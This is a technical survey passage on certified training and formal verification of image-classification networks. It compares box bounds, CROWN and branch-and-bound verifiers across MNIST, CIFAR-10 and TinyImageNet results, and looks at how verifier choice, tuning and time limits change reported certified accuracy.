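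The size of the gap does not depend on α alone. With α = 0.01, box bounds certified 96.67% of the MNIST test images at ε = 0.1 but only 0.11% of the TinyImageNet validation images at ε = 1/255. Branch and bound certified 98.38% on MNIST and 26.09% on TinyImageNet. MNIST is an easier task, and De Palma and colleagues also trained the MNIST network at ε = 0.2, twice the radius at which they verified it, so even loose bounds can be tight enough to certify an image.

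### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

The looseness of box bounds raises the question of whether training on tighter bounds would help. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five kinds of bound for both verification and training. To measure tightness, they verified one frozen, normally trained MNIST network at increasing radii and took the area under the curve of certified accuracy. They then trained the same architecture on each bound and verified each trained network at ε = 0.3 with the bound used to train it.

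| Bound | Tightness on the frozen network | Certified accuracy after training on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

The hBox method uses intervals only at unstable neurons and treats everything else exactly. DeepZ is equivalent to Fast-Lin. Apart from the near-tie between DeepZ and CROWN, the order of the methods in one column is the reverse of their order in the other. Training with box bounds produced the best network in five of six combinations of dataset and architecture. The exception was a fully connected network for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, where CROWN-IBP led by 41.1% to 40.4%.

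Training with hBox did worse than training with box bounds because gradient descent found worse weights, not because hBox verification is looser. Since hBox is strictly tighter than box bounds, the best possible weights for hBox must do at least as well as the best possible weights for box bounds, which Jovanović and colleagues state as a theorem. The theorem does not cover CROWN, which is not strictly tighter than box bounds.

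Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes, discontinuity and sensitivity. A small example shows the discontinuity. Let the network be ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight between −1 and 1. The true minimum is always 1. CROWN uses a flat lower line if w is at most 0, which gives the exact bound of 1. For positive w it switches to a line with slope 1, and the bound becomes

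$$\min_{-1 \le x \le 1}\,(x + w) + 1 = w.$$

Just to the right of w = 0, the bound drops from 1 to nearly 0. At w = 0.05, the gradient points toward larger w, which improves the bound slowly. Lowering w to 0 would restore the exact value at once, but the gradient doesn't reflect the jump. During verification the weight is fixed, so the jump loosens at most one bound, and running box bounds as well would tighten it again. When a large network is being trained, such jumps can occur at any unstable neuron.

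Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. The slope of CROWN's upper line is u/(u − l), and both l and u depend on the weights of earlier layers. Backward substitution combines these fractions layer by layer. Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights along the gradient and worked out the degree of the resulting ratio of polynomials. For a network with two hidden layers and 100 neurons in every layer, their formula gives a degree of up to 60,000 for CROWN and DeepZ, while the degree for box bounds and hBox is 1. A high-degree function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

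Of the five bounds, only Box is neither discontinuous nor sensitive. hBox is discontinuous, DeepZ is sensitive, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP have both problems. This pattern fits the results, and it persisted when Jovanović and colleagues changed the initialisation, the optimiser and the learning rate. But five bounds are too few to separate the effects of the two problems, especially as every bound tighter than Box has at least one of them.

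### Smoothing the loss

Because Jovanović and colleagues verified each network with its own training bound, their comparison changes the verifier along with the training. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, removed that complication by verifying every network with MN-BaB. They also tried to overcome the paradox by replacing the loss L at the weights θ with its average over random nearby weights:

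$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta + \xi)\big], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Under mild conditions, this average is continuous and differentiable everywhere, even if L has jumps. The standard deviation σ must be large enough to smooth away the bad local minima but small enough not to flatten the good ones.

Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so Balauca and colleagues used two approximations. PGPE evaluates the loss at pairs of opposite random shifts in the weights and moves towards the shift with the lower loss, without computing gradients. RGS averages the gradients at a few shifted copies of the weights, two in their experiments, and runs up to 40 times faster. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. CNN3 and CNN5 are smaller than CNN7.

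| Network | Data, ε | Trained on box bounds | Trained on CROWN | CROWN with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN3 | MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 91.53 (PGPE) |
| CNN3 | MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.28 (PGPE) |
| CNN3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 38.95 (PGPE) |
| CNN3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 22.19 (PGPE) |
| CNN5 | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82 | 95.95 | 97.15 (RGS) |
| CNN5 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36 | 53.16 | 54.91 (RGS) |

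On CNN3 without smoothing, the paradox remains when the verifier changes. The networks trained with CROWN really are less robust. Their adversarial accuracy is within 0.04 points of their certified accuracy, so a better verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most 0.04 points.

On CNN5 at 2/255, however, training on CROWN bounds without smoothing beats training on box bounds by 7.80 points, so the paradox does not always hold. Balauca and colleagues expect tightness to matter more in deeper networks, where box errors grow through more layers. The radius may also matter, since Jovanović and colleagues tested only large radii, 0.3 and 8/255.

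Smoothing with PGPE made CROWN the best training bound in all four CNN3 settings, partly because PGPE lowered the results for box bounds by 3.2 to 4.2 points. Compared with ordinary training on box bounds, CROWN with PGPE scored 0.30 and 1.26 points higher at the small radii and 2.95 and 3.53 points lower at the large ones.

RGS improved on plain CROWN training in both CNN5 settings, by 1.20 and 1.75 points, but it is doubtful that it did so by getting past the jumps. In the one-neuron example with w = 0.05 and shifts of 0.1 in both directions, PGPE compares a bound of 0.15 at w = 0.15 with a bound of 1 at w = −0.05, and correctly moves w down. RGS averages a gradient of 1 with a gradient of 0 and moves w up. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not recover the gradient of the smoothed loss when the original loss is discontinuous. They also acknowledge that the known flaws may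 not be the only causes of the paradox.

RGS only doubles the computation needed for training, but Balauca and colleagues found that CROWN bounds themselves require too much computation to train CNN7, the architecture with the largest verifier gaps.

### A good bound for training and a good bound for verification

The weights are fixed during verification, so only the bound's value matters. The bound must be sound, and a higher one is always at least as useful. In training, the bound matters through the weights its gradient leads to, and it doesn't have to be sound. SABR's loss covers only a small part of the allowed set, yet MN-BaB can certify the resulting networks on the whole set.

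Müller and colleagues changed only the bounds in SABR's training loss, replacing the box bounds on the small box with CROWN-IBP bounds, which are generally tighter. They again verified with MN-BaB. Certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images fell from 61.0% to 56.7%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 80.4% to 80.3%. Using a strong verifier after training therefore doesn't require equally tight bounds during training.

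The training loss also does not have to be close to the true worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested the common assumption that it does by holding back a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and training on the rest with several values of α, or of λ for SABR. They estimated the worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per wrong class on 100 of the held-back images. They selected one setting whose training loss came closest to this estimate and another that minimised the sum of the clean loss and the branch-and-bound loss. After retraining on all the training images, they measured the following test accuracies, in percent.

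| Loss | ε | Closest to the worst case: setting | Clean | Certified | Lowest sum of losses: setting | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 2/255 | 0.003 | 81.93 | 61.12 | 0.01 | 79.95 | 63.70 |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 0.003 | 79.86 | 62.43 | 0.007 | 79.26 | 63.33 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.003 | 81.48 | 60.01 | 0.01 | 79.69 | 63.33 |
| CC-IBP | 8/255 | 0.7 | 51.45 | 35.29 | 0.5 | 53.62 | 35.11 |
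| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 0.3 | 57.15 | 33.84 | 0.3 | 57.15 | 33.84 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.7 | 51.95 | 35.01 | 0.4 | 57.23 | 33.47 |

At 2/255, for all three losses, the settings closest to the worst-case loss gave certified accuracy 0.90 to 3.32 points lower than the better settings, which overestimated that loss. The evidence is weaker at 8/255, where the closest settings for CC-IBP and SABR had lower clean accuracy but slightly higher certified accuracy. The SABR networks at 2/255 are the oddest case. De Palma and colleagues placed the small box using a training radius of 4.2/255, so the box could lie well outside the set that the verifier later had to cover, yet the network with λ = 0.01 still reached a certified accuracy of 63.33%.

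## Whether the verifier matters more than the training method

Papers on certified training usually rank methods in one table of certified accuracies. If the entries come from different verifiers, a method may lead because of better training, a better verifier or both. Mao and colleagues note that such mixtures are common because rerunning older methods takes so much computation that authors copy the results from earlier papers, even though the verifiers and time limits differ.

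The main comparison by De Palma and colleagues uses different verifiers for different training methods. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it lists certified accuracies of 63.24% for MTL-IBP with branch and bound, 60.5% for COLT with mixed-integer programming, and 53.97% for CROWN-IBP with box bounds. MTL-IBP therefore seems to lead CROWN-IBP by 9.27 points. But Müller and colleagues had certified 58.19% with MN-BaB on a network that is probably closely related to that CROWN-IBP one, which would cut the lead to 5.05 points. On that estimate, nearly half of MTL-IBP's apparent advantage came from the newer verifier. At 8/255, the same correction shrinks its lead over IBP from 0.47 points to 0.14.

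### One verifier and equal tuning

Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods in a single code base, using the same architecture and systematically searching each method's settings. They verified every network with the same procedure, ending with MN-BaB. The table shows their results, in percent, beside the published ones for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| Training | Published: clean | Published: certified | Retrained: clean | Retrained: certified |
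|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 | 52.85 | 67.49 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 | 53.97 | 67.60 | 57.11 |
| SABR | 79.24 | 62.84 | 77.86 | 63.61 |
| TAPS | 75.09 | 61.56 | 74.44 | 61.27 |
| STAPS | 79.76 | 62.98 | 77.05 | 64.21 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 | 63.24 | 78.82 | 64.41 |

MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from 10.39 points to 8.42, so most of it remained. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best published method had led IBP by 0.52 points, but after retraining the best method led by only 0.15, about the size of the variation between training seeds.

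The published IBP and CROWN-IBP results came from box bounds, and Mao and colleagues also ran box bounds on their own networks, so we can tell how much of the gain over the published results came from the verifier. With box bounds, the retrained IBP network reached 54.22%, 1.37 points above the published result. Verifying it with MN-BaB added the remaining 1.77 points of the gain. The published MTL-IBP result already came from branch and bound, so its gain of 1.17 points is almost entirely due to training. Retraining helped IBP and MTL-IBP by similar amounts, and MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank mainly because IBP was now also verified with branch and bound.

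The retrained CROWN-IBP network's certified accuracy also rose by 3.14 points, but with box bounds it reached only 49.92%, 4.05 points below the published figure. MN-BaB then added 7.19 points. If we start instead with Müller and colleagues' re-verification of the older network, the verifier adds 4.22 points and retraining takes away 1.08. Either way, the improvement comes from the verifier, and the new network may well be worse than the old one, since its clean accuracy is also almost four points lower. But the verifier's contribution is 7.19 points in one order and 4.22 in the other, because a gain has no unique split into a verifier part and a training part when the verifier's effect depends on the network.

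### Tuning and implementation

The training part is harder to divide. Mao and colleagues changed how their code handles batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer using their mean and variance over a batch of images. In some earlier code, these statistics changed between running the attack and calculating the loss, so different parts of the loss came from slightly different networks. Fixing this let them mix the ordinary loss on clean images into the robust loss, but the mixing weight became one more setting to tune, so the effects of the fix and the tuning can't be fully separated.

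Variation between random seeds also complicates the comparison. According to Mao and colleagues, published results are often the best of three seeds, so rerunning the old code with the same settings rarely reproduces them. Their own headline results come from one fixed seed. For IBP at 2/255, the average over three seeds was 55.32%, which is 0.67 points below the headline figure. That gap is about half the 1.37-point gain from training.

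Mao and colleagues partly break down the gain over the published result in one case, IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The published result was 93.10%. The same settings in the new code gave 93.18%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. Tuning seems to account for nearly all of the gain, though they warn against treating the figures as a faithful breakdown.

For IBP, a single training setting can matter as much as the verifier. When Mao and colleagues varied only the strength of the L1 penalty, which discourages large network weights, certified accuracy at 2/255 ranged from 54.11% to 55.99%. This 1.88-point range is slightly wider than the 1.77-point gap between verifiers on the best of those networks.

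Code and settings can even change how the methods rank. Mao and colleagues trained the smaller CNN5 with both their own code and De Palma and colleagues' code, apparently on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

| Training | Certified, code of Mao and colleagues | Certified, code of De Palma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 92.88 | 81.81 |
| SABR | 92.62 | 90.87 |
| MTL-IBP | 92.49 | 91.45 |

MTL-IBP leads IBP by 9.64 points with the older code but trails it by 0.39 with the newer code. Mao and colleagues present this as a test of the implementation, with settings tuned for CNN7 in both cases. Some of the difference may still come from tuning, because it is unclear whether the settings were identical. The older settings may also have suited CNN5 badly, since nobody had tuned them for it.

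### Two training methods, two verifiers

With the networks frozen, a two-by-two comparison can show the effects of training and verification. These are Mao and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, in percent.

| | Box bounds | MN-BaB | Gain from the stronger verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP network | 54.22 | 55.99 | 1.77 |
| MTL-IBP network | 0.62 | 64.41 | 63.79 |
| MTL-IBP's lead | −53.60 | 8.42 | |

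MTL-IBP's lead changes by 62.02 points between the two columns, from −53.60 to 8.42. It would be the same in both if the effects of the verifier and the training method simply added up. Statisticians call this difference an interaction. It is larger than the effect of training under the strong verifier, and it reverses the ranking. The average effect of choosing MTL-IBP, −22.59 points, is misleading because it describes neither column.

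Only one column ranks the networks correctly by true robust accuracy, and box bounds wrongly rank the IBP network above the MTL-IBP network. Attacks show that true robust accuracy is at most 56.10% for the IBP network and 67.69% for the MTL-IBP network. The MTL-IBP network is more robust by between 8.31 and 11.70 points.

The reversal extends to all six certified training methods in the benchmark. With box bounds, the order from best to worst is IBP, CROWN-IBP, TAPS, SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP, and with MN-BaB it is exactly the opposite. Some adjacent methods are too close to separate, such as STAPS and MTL-IBP, which differ by only 0.10 points with box bounds and 0.20 with MN-BaB. CROWN-IBP bounds give the same order as box bounds, except that CROWN-IBP training moves ahead of IBP by 0.29 points.

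Better low-compute bounds reduce the interaction. With CROWN-IBP bounds instead of box bounds, the IBP network scores 54.57% and the MTL-IBP network 23.31%. MTL-IBP then trails by 31.26 points instead of 53.60, and the interaction falls to 39.68. The size of the verifier effect therefore depends on which weak verifier is used as the baseline, and box bounds are the most extreme choice.

The reversal depends on using an MTL-IBP network that nobody limited to box bounds would choose. If MTL-IBP were tuned for box bounds, it could become IBP training, so its lead with those bounds would be about zero and the ranking would no longer reverse.

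The interaction is still present, but weaker. The gap between IBP with box bounds and MTL-IBP with MN-BaB is 10.19 points. Changing only the verifier gives 1.77 points, and changing only the training method gives roughly nothing. The other 8.42 points require both changes.

Whether the verifier or the training method matters more depends on which ones are compared. With MN-BaB, the best and worst of the six training methods differ by 8.42 points in certified accuracy. Replacing MN-BaB with CROWN-IBP bounds lowers certified accuracy by less than that on the IBP and CROWN-IBP networks (1.42 and 2.25 points) and by more on the other four (11.13 to 41.10 points). The choice between two strong verifiers matters far less than the training method, since MN-BaB and OVAL disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images at this radius. Training also affects clean accuracy, which does not depend on the verifier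 and is 11.33 points higher for the MTL-IBP network than for the IBP network.

### The ranking under CROWN

CROWN is a more realistic weak verifier than box bounds, and Kaulen and colleagues used it when they checked their training software. They retrained four methods on CIFAR-10 with settings from the original papers, to make sure that any later improvement would not come from the software. The table gives their results in percent.

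| Training | ε | Clean | Certified by CROWN | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 67.26 | 53.97 | 57.82 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.35 | 53.21 | 57.50 |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 80.04 | 50.09 | 68.76 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.66 | 46.29 | 64.06 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 51.67 | 34.47 | 38.77 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.04 | 33.63 | 36.93 |
| CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 46.83 | 33.13 | 35.68 |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.34 | 32.33 | 38.06 |

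At 2/255, the two older methods rank highest under CROWN, with IBP ahead of MTL-IBP by 3.12 points and SABR by 6.92. No sound verifier could certify more than 57.50% of images for this IBP network, because attacks succeed on all the others. That limit is well below the 63.24% that De Palma and colleagues certified for MTL-IBP with branch and bound.

The comparison is indirect, because Kaulen and colleagues did not run a complete verifier on these retrained networks. Their table establishes only that the retrained MTL-IBP network's true robust accuracy lies between 50.09% and 68.76%, which includes the whole range for IBP. Branch and bound would have to add more than 7.41 points to the CROWN result to exceed IBP's upper limit. It added 11.89 points for the network of De Palma and colleagues, which had the same training settings and started from a similar 51.35%. A reversal is therefore very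 likely, but the table alone doesn't prove it.

CROWN-IBP's top ranking is less certain because its certified accuracy of 53.97% is identical to the figure in the original paper, even though the clean accuracies differ by more than four points and the original figure came from box bounds. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error. The comparison between IBP and MTL-IBP doesn't depend on CROWN-IBP's figure.

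The column of published results that Kaulen and colleagues print beside their own also mixes verifiers. It lists 51.35% for MTL-IBP, from the better of CROWN and box bounds, and 62.84% for SABR, from the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB. A reader who missed the footnote would think SABR led by more than 11 points, but the published figure for MTL-IBP with branch and bound is 63.24%.

### Why 8/255 looks different

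At 8/255, the same two-by-two comparison has to combine networks from different papers, because Mao and colleagues give no box-bound results at that radius. The IBP row comes from Müller and colleagues, who re-verified a published network, and the MTL-IBP row comes from De Palma and colleagues.

| | Low-compute bounds | Branch and bound | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP network | 34.97 | 35.30 | 0.33 |
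| MTL-IBP network | 34.64 | 35.44 | 0.80 |
| MTL-IBP's lead | −0.33 | 0.14 | |

The differences change sign here too, but they are too small to mean much. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, the standard deviation of certified accuracy across seeds at this radius was 0.28 points for IBP and 0.18 for MTL-IBP.

The training method makes little difference to certified accuracy either. Apart from CROWN-IBP, at 32.59%, all of Mao and colleagues' certified training methods fall between 35.11% and 35.41%. Clean accuracy varies more, from 48.51% for IBP to 54.28% for MTL-IBP, so at 8/255 the newer methods mainly improve accuracy on unaltered images.

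In Kaulen and colleagues' CROWN results, MTL-IBP is 2.14 points behind SABR at this radius. But the ranges between certified and adversarial accuracy overlap for all four networks, so the order may not reflect their true robustness.

A different architecture has produced a larger gain at 8/255. SortNet limits how fast the network's output can change with its input, and De Palma and colleagues list its certified accuracy as 40.39%. Mao and colleagues' six certified-training networks each withstood attack on at most 36.11% of the images, so no verifier could certify as high an accuracy for them. But at 2/255, SortNet's published 56.94% is well below MTL-IBP's certified accuracy.

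### Comparing methods across their whole range

Each training method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a comparison of single networks also depends on the balance each research group chose. Kaulen and colleagues compared Pareto fronts instead. A network is on the front if the search found no other network that is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 training trials for each method and benchmark, using a search program to choose the settings. Complete verification of every network would have taken too long, so during the search they measured certified accuracy with box bounds, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. They then ran αβ-CROWN on the networks on the resulting Pareto front, or on a representative selection when several were nearly the same.

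The table compares certified accuracies from Mao and colleagues' benchmark with the highest that Kaulen and colleagues list for each method in their comparison with earlier work. Both groups used strong verifiers, so most of the difference should come from training.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255: Mao | CIFAR-10, 2/255: Kaulen | TinyImageNet, 1/255: Mao | TinyImageNet, 1/255: Kaulen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
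| IBP | 55.99 | 55.99 | 19.82 | 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11 | 60.94 | 22.14 | 22.20 |
| SABR | 63.61 | 64.44 | 20.96 | 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41 | 64.54 | 27.73 | 30.67 |

Two gains are as large as many claimed advances in method. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained 3.83 points in certified accuracy and 8.73 in clean accuracy, halving its gap to MTL-IBP. On TinyImageNet, SABR gained 7.90 points, and MTL-IBP's lead over it fell from 6.77 points to 1.81. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of this kind of improvement to a gradual transition from the clean loss to the certified loss, which later work had dropped as unnecessary. They also left out a shortcut in the loss calculation that Mao and colleagues had used.

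The difference between IBP and MTL-IBP at 2/255 hardly changed, going from 8.42 to 8.55 points. It is the best-supported effect of training method in these comparisons because it has now appeared in two separate rounds of tuning with strong verifiers.

Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP is better overall. On both benchmarks in the table, SABR tends to have the higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, the combined front includes networks from all four methods, and IBP and CROWN-IBP are best in the part with higher clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as insignificant because that was the largest standard deviation they saw between seeds.

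### Can CROWN stand in for a complete verifier?

The search used incomplete verifiers to pick promising networks, so its success depends on whether they rank networks in roughly the same order as a complete verifier. Kaulen and colleagues checked this for the networks on each front with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The table shows the correlation between CROWN and αβ-CROWN results, with the number of networks in brackets.

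| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.74 (11) | 1.00 (13) | 0.62 (9) |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 (10) | 1.00 (8) | 0.70 (5) |
| SABR | 0.67 (11) | 0.84 (12) | 0.39 (7) |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 (10) | 0.98 (12) | 1.00 (2) |

The mean correlation is 0.76, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as high overall. The mean includes the value for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, which comes from two networks and so, barring ties, could only have been 1 or −1. Without that value, the mean is 0.74.

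The contrast between the radii fits the frozen-network results. At 8/255, where complete verification adds little, CROWN gives almost the same ranking. At 2/255, CROWN is least reliable for MTL-IBP, the method with the largest verifier gap in Mao and colleagues' benchmark. But with only ten networks, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.33 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, which is too wide to tell whether CROWN's ranking of these networks is moderately good or useless.

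The selection of networks causes a further problem. Only networks that did well under the incomplete verifiers reached the front, and at 2/255 the search was restricted to those with at least 40% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore never completely verified any network that did badly with CROWN but would have done very well with branch and bound, and the correlations exclude it. However, networks on a front can be very similar, which makes small reversals in rank more likely and could lower the correlation. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis gives an incomplete picture, but note that the search still found networks that beat earlier results.

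These correlations also compare different settings of one method, so they don't measure how well CROWN ranks different methods. The retrained IBP and MTL-IBP networks suggest that it ranks them poorly at 2/255. CROWN may therefore be good enough for tuning one method but a poor basis for comparing several.

### Certified training in 2026

The newest training papers verify their networks with branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues used αβ-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, used OVAL with a limit of 600 seconds. Two papers don't establish a general practice, but both also retrained networks with the older methods and verified them in the same way as the new ones, which avoids the problem of copied results.

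De Palma uses knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, learns partly from the outputs or internal values of another, the teacher. De Palma starts from an adversarially trained teacher and trains the student with a certified training loss plus a penalty that keeps its last hidden layer close to the teacher's. The aim is to pass on some of the teacher's higher clean accuracy without making the student hard to verify.

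The table shows mean certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, in percent, over six training runs for CC-IBP and four for the other methods.

| Training loss | Without a teacher | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 63.51 | 64.43 |
| SABR | 63.54 | 64.33 |
| MTL-IBP | 63.21 | 64.09 |
| IBP-R | 60.84 | 61.74 |

Training with a teacher adds 0.79 to 0.92 percentage points of certified accuracy and 1.41 to 1.84 points of clean accuracy. For CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, the 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy with and without a teacher don't overlap. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, none of the methods tested showed a clear gain in certified accuracy.

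Without a teacher, CC-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP are within 0.33 points of one another. Choosing among these losses therefore matters much less than choosing between CROWN and branch and bound, which changed results by more than 11 points on De Palma and colleagues' earlier CC-IBP and MTL-IBP networks. Changing the verifier between table rows could easily hide even the gain from distillation, or create a false one.

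The best strength for the distillation penalty also depends on the verifier. As De Palma increased the strength at 2/255, certified accuracy rose and then fell. It peaked at a lower strength with the better of CROWN and box bounds than with branch and bound, so a researcher using only the weaker verifiers would have picked a different network.

Even with a strong verifier, certified robustness still depends heavily on how the network was trained. De Palma ran branch and bound on the first 500 test images for each adversarially trained teacher and for the student trained from it with CC-IBP. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher withstood attack on 73.26% of the full test set and the student on 70.71%. Branch and bound certified 64.4% of the 500 images for the student, but only 1.2%, or six images, for the teacher. At 8/255, it certified 35.8% for the student and none for the teacher. On TinyImageNet,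 it certified 32.6% for the student and 17.4% for the teacher, so adversarial training doesn't always make a network almost impossible to certify.

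## Time limits, software differences and false proofs

On large networks, even a complete verifier usually certifies less than the true robust accuracy. The time limit ends the search on some images, and the software can't process some networks at all. These failures lower certified accuracy, but a faulty program can raise it by reporting false proofs.

### What a longer time limit buys

The number of leaves can double with each neuron that the search has to split, so a longer time limit or a faster processor that allows ten times as many leaves lets the search split only about three more neurons. A better rule for choosing splits can help more, as it did in Wang and colleagues' tests on the Base network.

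Kaulen and colleagues verified the networks on their Pareto fronts using αβ-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, then measured the effect of shorter limits. The table gives the total verification time for all the networks on each front.

| Data, ε | Training | Networks | Hours at 1,000 s | Shorter limit | Hours at shorter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 10 | 1,311 | 100 s | 208 |
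| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 11 | 1,585 | 100 s | 227 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 2 | 208 | 250 s | 119 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 7 | 888 | 250 s | 445 |

According to the main text, the shorter limits preserved the fronts, but according to the appendix, 100 seconds was enough to recover most of the CIFAR-10 configurations, and certified accuracy still rose with longer limits. The paper also gives the time saving as more than a factor of ten, but the CIFAR-10 hours work out to factors of 6.3 and 7.0.

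The running times also give a rough range for the share of images still open after 100 seconds. The short runs on the MTL-IBP networks averaged 7.5 seconds per image. Each open image took the full 100 seconds, so at most 7.5% of the images were open. Stopping early saved an average of 39.7 seconds per image and at most 900 seconds on any one image, so at least 4.4% were open. The same calculation for SABR gives 4.9% to 7.4%. Both ranges assume that every run stops exactly at its limit.

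So about 84% of the computing time for MTL-IBP went on the last 900 seconds of the searches for these few images. The hours don't show how many of these images αβ-CROWN eventually certified, refuted or left undecided.

If a shorter time limit lowers every network's certified accuracy by about one point, the same networks stay on the front, because the front depends only on how the networks compare with one another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend short limits for finding good networks and long ones for final results in papers. Comparing a network verified for 100 seconds with one verified for 1,000 would still favour the second.

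The time limit matters most where branch and bound can certify the most additional images. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, αβ-CROWN took an average of 47 seconds per image for the MTL-IBP networks and 7 seconds for the IBP networks. At 8/255, the averages were 12 and 14 seconds, respectively.

A short time limit can also favour some architectures. Kaulen and colleagues compared CNN7 with smaller, deeper and wider networks under a 300-second limit, and they warn that wider networks might do better with more time. Each bound on a wide network takes more computation, so the search covers fewer subcases within the limit.

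Memory has a similar effect, because a graphics processor with less memory would have to bound fewer subcases at once and would probably complete fewer in 1,000 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues set the batch size, the number of subcases bounded at once, as high as their hardware allowed. On an Nvidia H100, it was 1,024 for CNN7 on CIFAR-10, 512 for the wider version and 16 on TinyImageNet. They kept αβ-CROWN's standard settings because tuned settings might have favoured one training method or architecture, although they describe careful tuning as crucial for strong results.

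Kaulen and colleagues would prefer certified training to produce networks that can be verified quickly, rather than gain a few more proofs through ever longer time limits. This would make certified accuracy less sensitive to hardware. It would also change the goal, since a network with high true robust accuracy but slow proofs would rank lower.

### Eight complete verifiers on the same networks

The near-agreement that Mao and colleagues found between MN-BaB and OVAL doesn't extend to every network. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) ran eight complete verifiers on 79 published networks, using about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. They kept each verifier's default settings, as a practitioner probably would, and found that no verifier was best on every problem.

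*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) gives the detailed counts. Each network had 100 test images, and each query had a one-hour limit. The table covers the 25 MNIST and 25 CIFAR-10 networks in the main ReLU category at ε = 0.012, about 3/255. A query counts as decided if it ended in a proof or a counterexample. The first three verifiers used a GPU, and the other five ran on a single CPU core. BaDNB is part of OVAL.

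| Verifier | MNIST: decided | MNIST: proved | CIFAR-10: decided | CIFAR-10: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 2,247 | 2,143 | 1,828 | 61 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 2,025 | 1,639 | 16 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 1,072 | 2,332 | 86 |
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 1,675 | 841 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 1,686 | 76 | 26 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 995 | 400 | 6 |
| Neurify | 871 | 748 | 915 | 20 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 161 | 307 | 0 |

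Only proofs count towards certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the three GPU verifiers together decided 2,364 of the 2,500 queries, but 2,262 of those ended in counterexamples and 102 in proofs. The 1,048 queries that all three decided all ended in counterexamples, so there was no image that all three proved robust. BaDNB and αβ-CROWN each proved some images robust that none of the other seven verifiers could.

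BaDNB proved about half as many MNIST images as MN-BaB but more than five times as many CIFAR-10 images. Both differences reflect software problems as well as the quality of the proofs. On MNIST, BaDNB failed on many queries because of unsupported network structures or unspecified technical problems. On CIFAR-10, MN-BaB and αβ-CROWN often stopped with undefined errors. Mao and colleagues, by contrast, compared BaDNB and MN-BaB on networks that both could process.

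The largest gap probably due to software alone is on six MNIST networks that use the smooth tanh function instead of ReLU. VeriNet proved 527 of the 600 images robust, αβ-CROWN proved 291, and MN-BaB returned an error on every query. These results would give certified accuracies of 87.8%, 48.5% and 0% on these images. αβ-CROWN averaged little more than a second on the queries it decided, so the undecided ones were probably from networks it couldn't process.

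A verifier can fail on a query because of the image format the network expects. Neurify accepts images with two or four dimensions, and most of the MNIST queries it failed on came from networks that expected three. Another verifier, nnenum, often ran out of memory on queries when limited to 3 GB. When König raised the limit to 30 GB, nnenum ran out of time on many of those queries instead and solved few additional ones.

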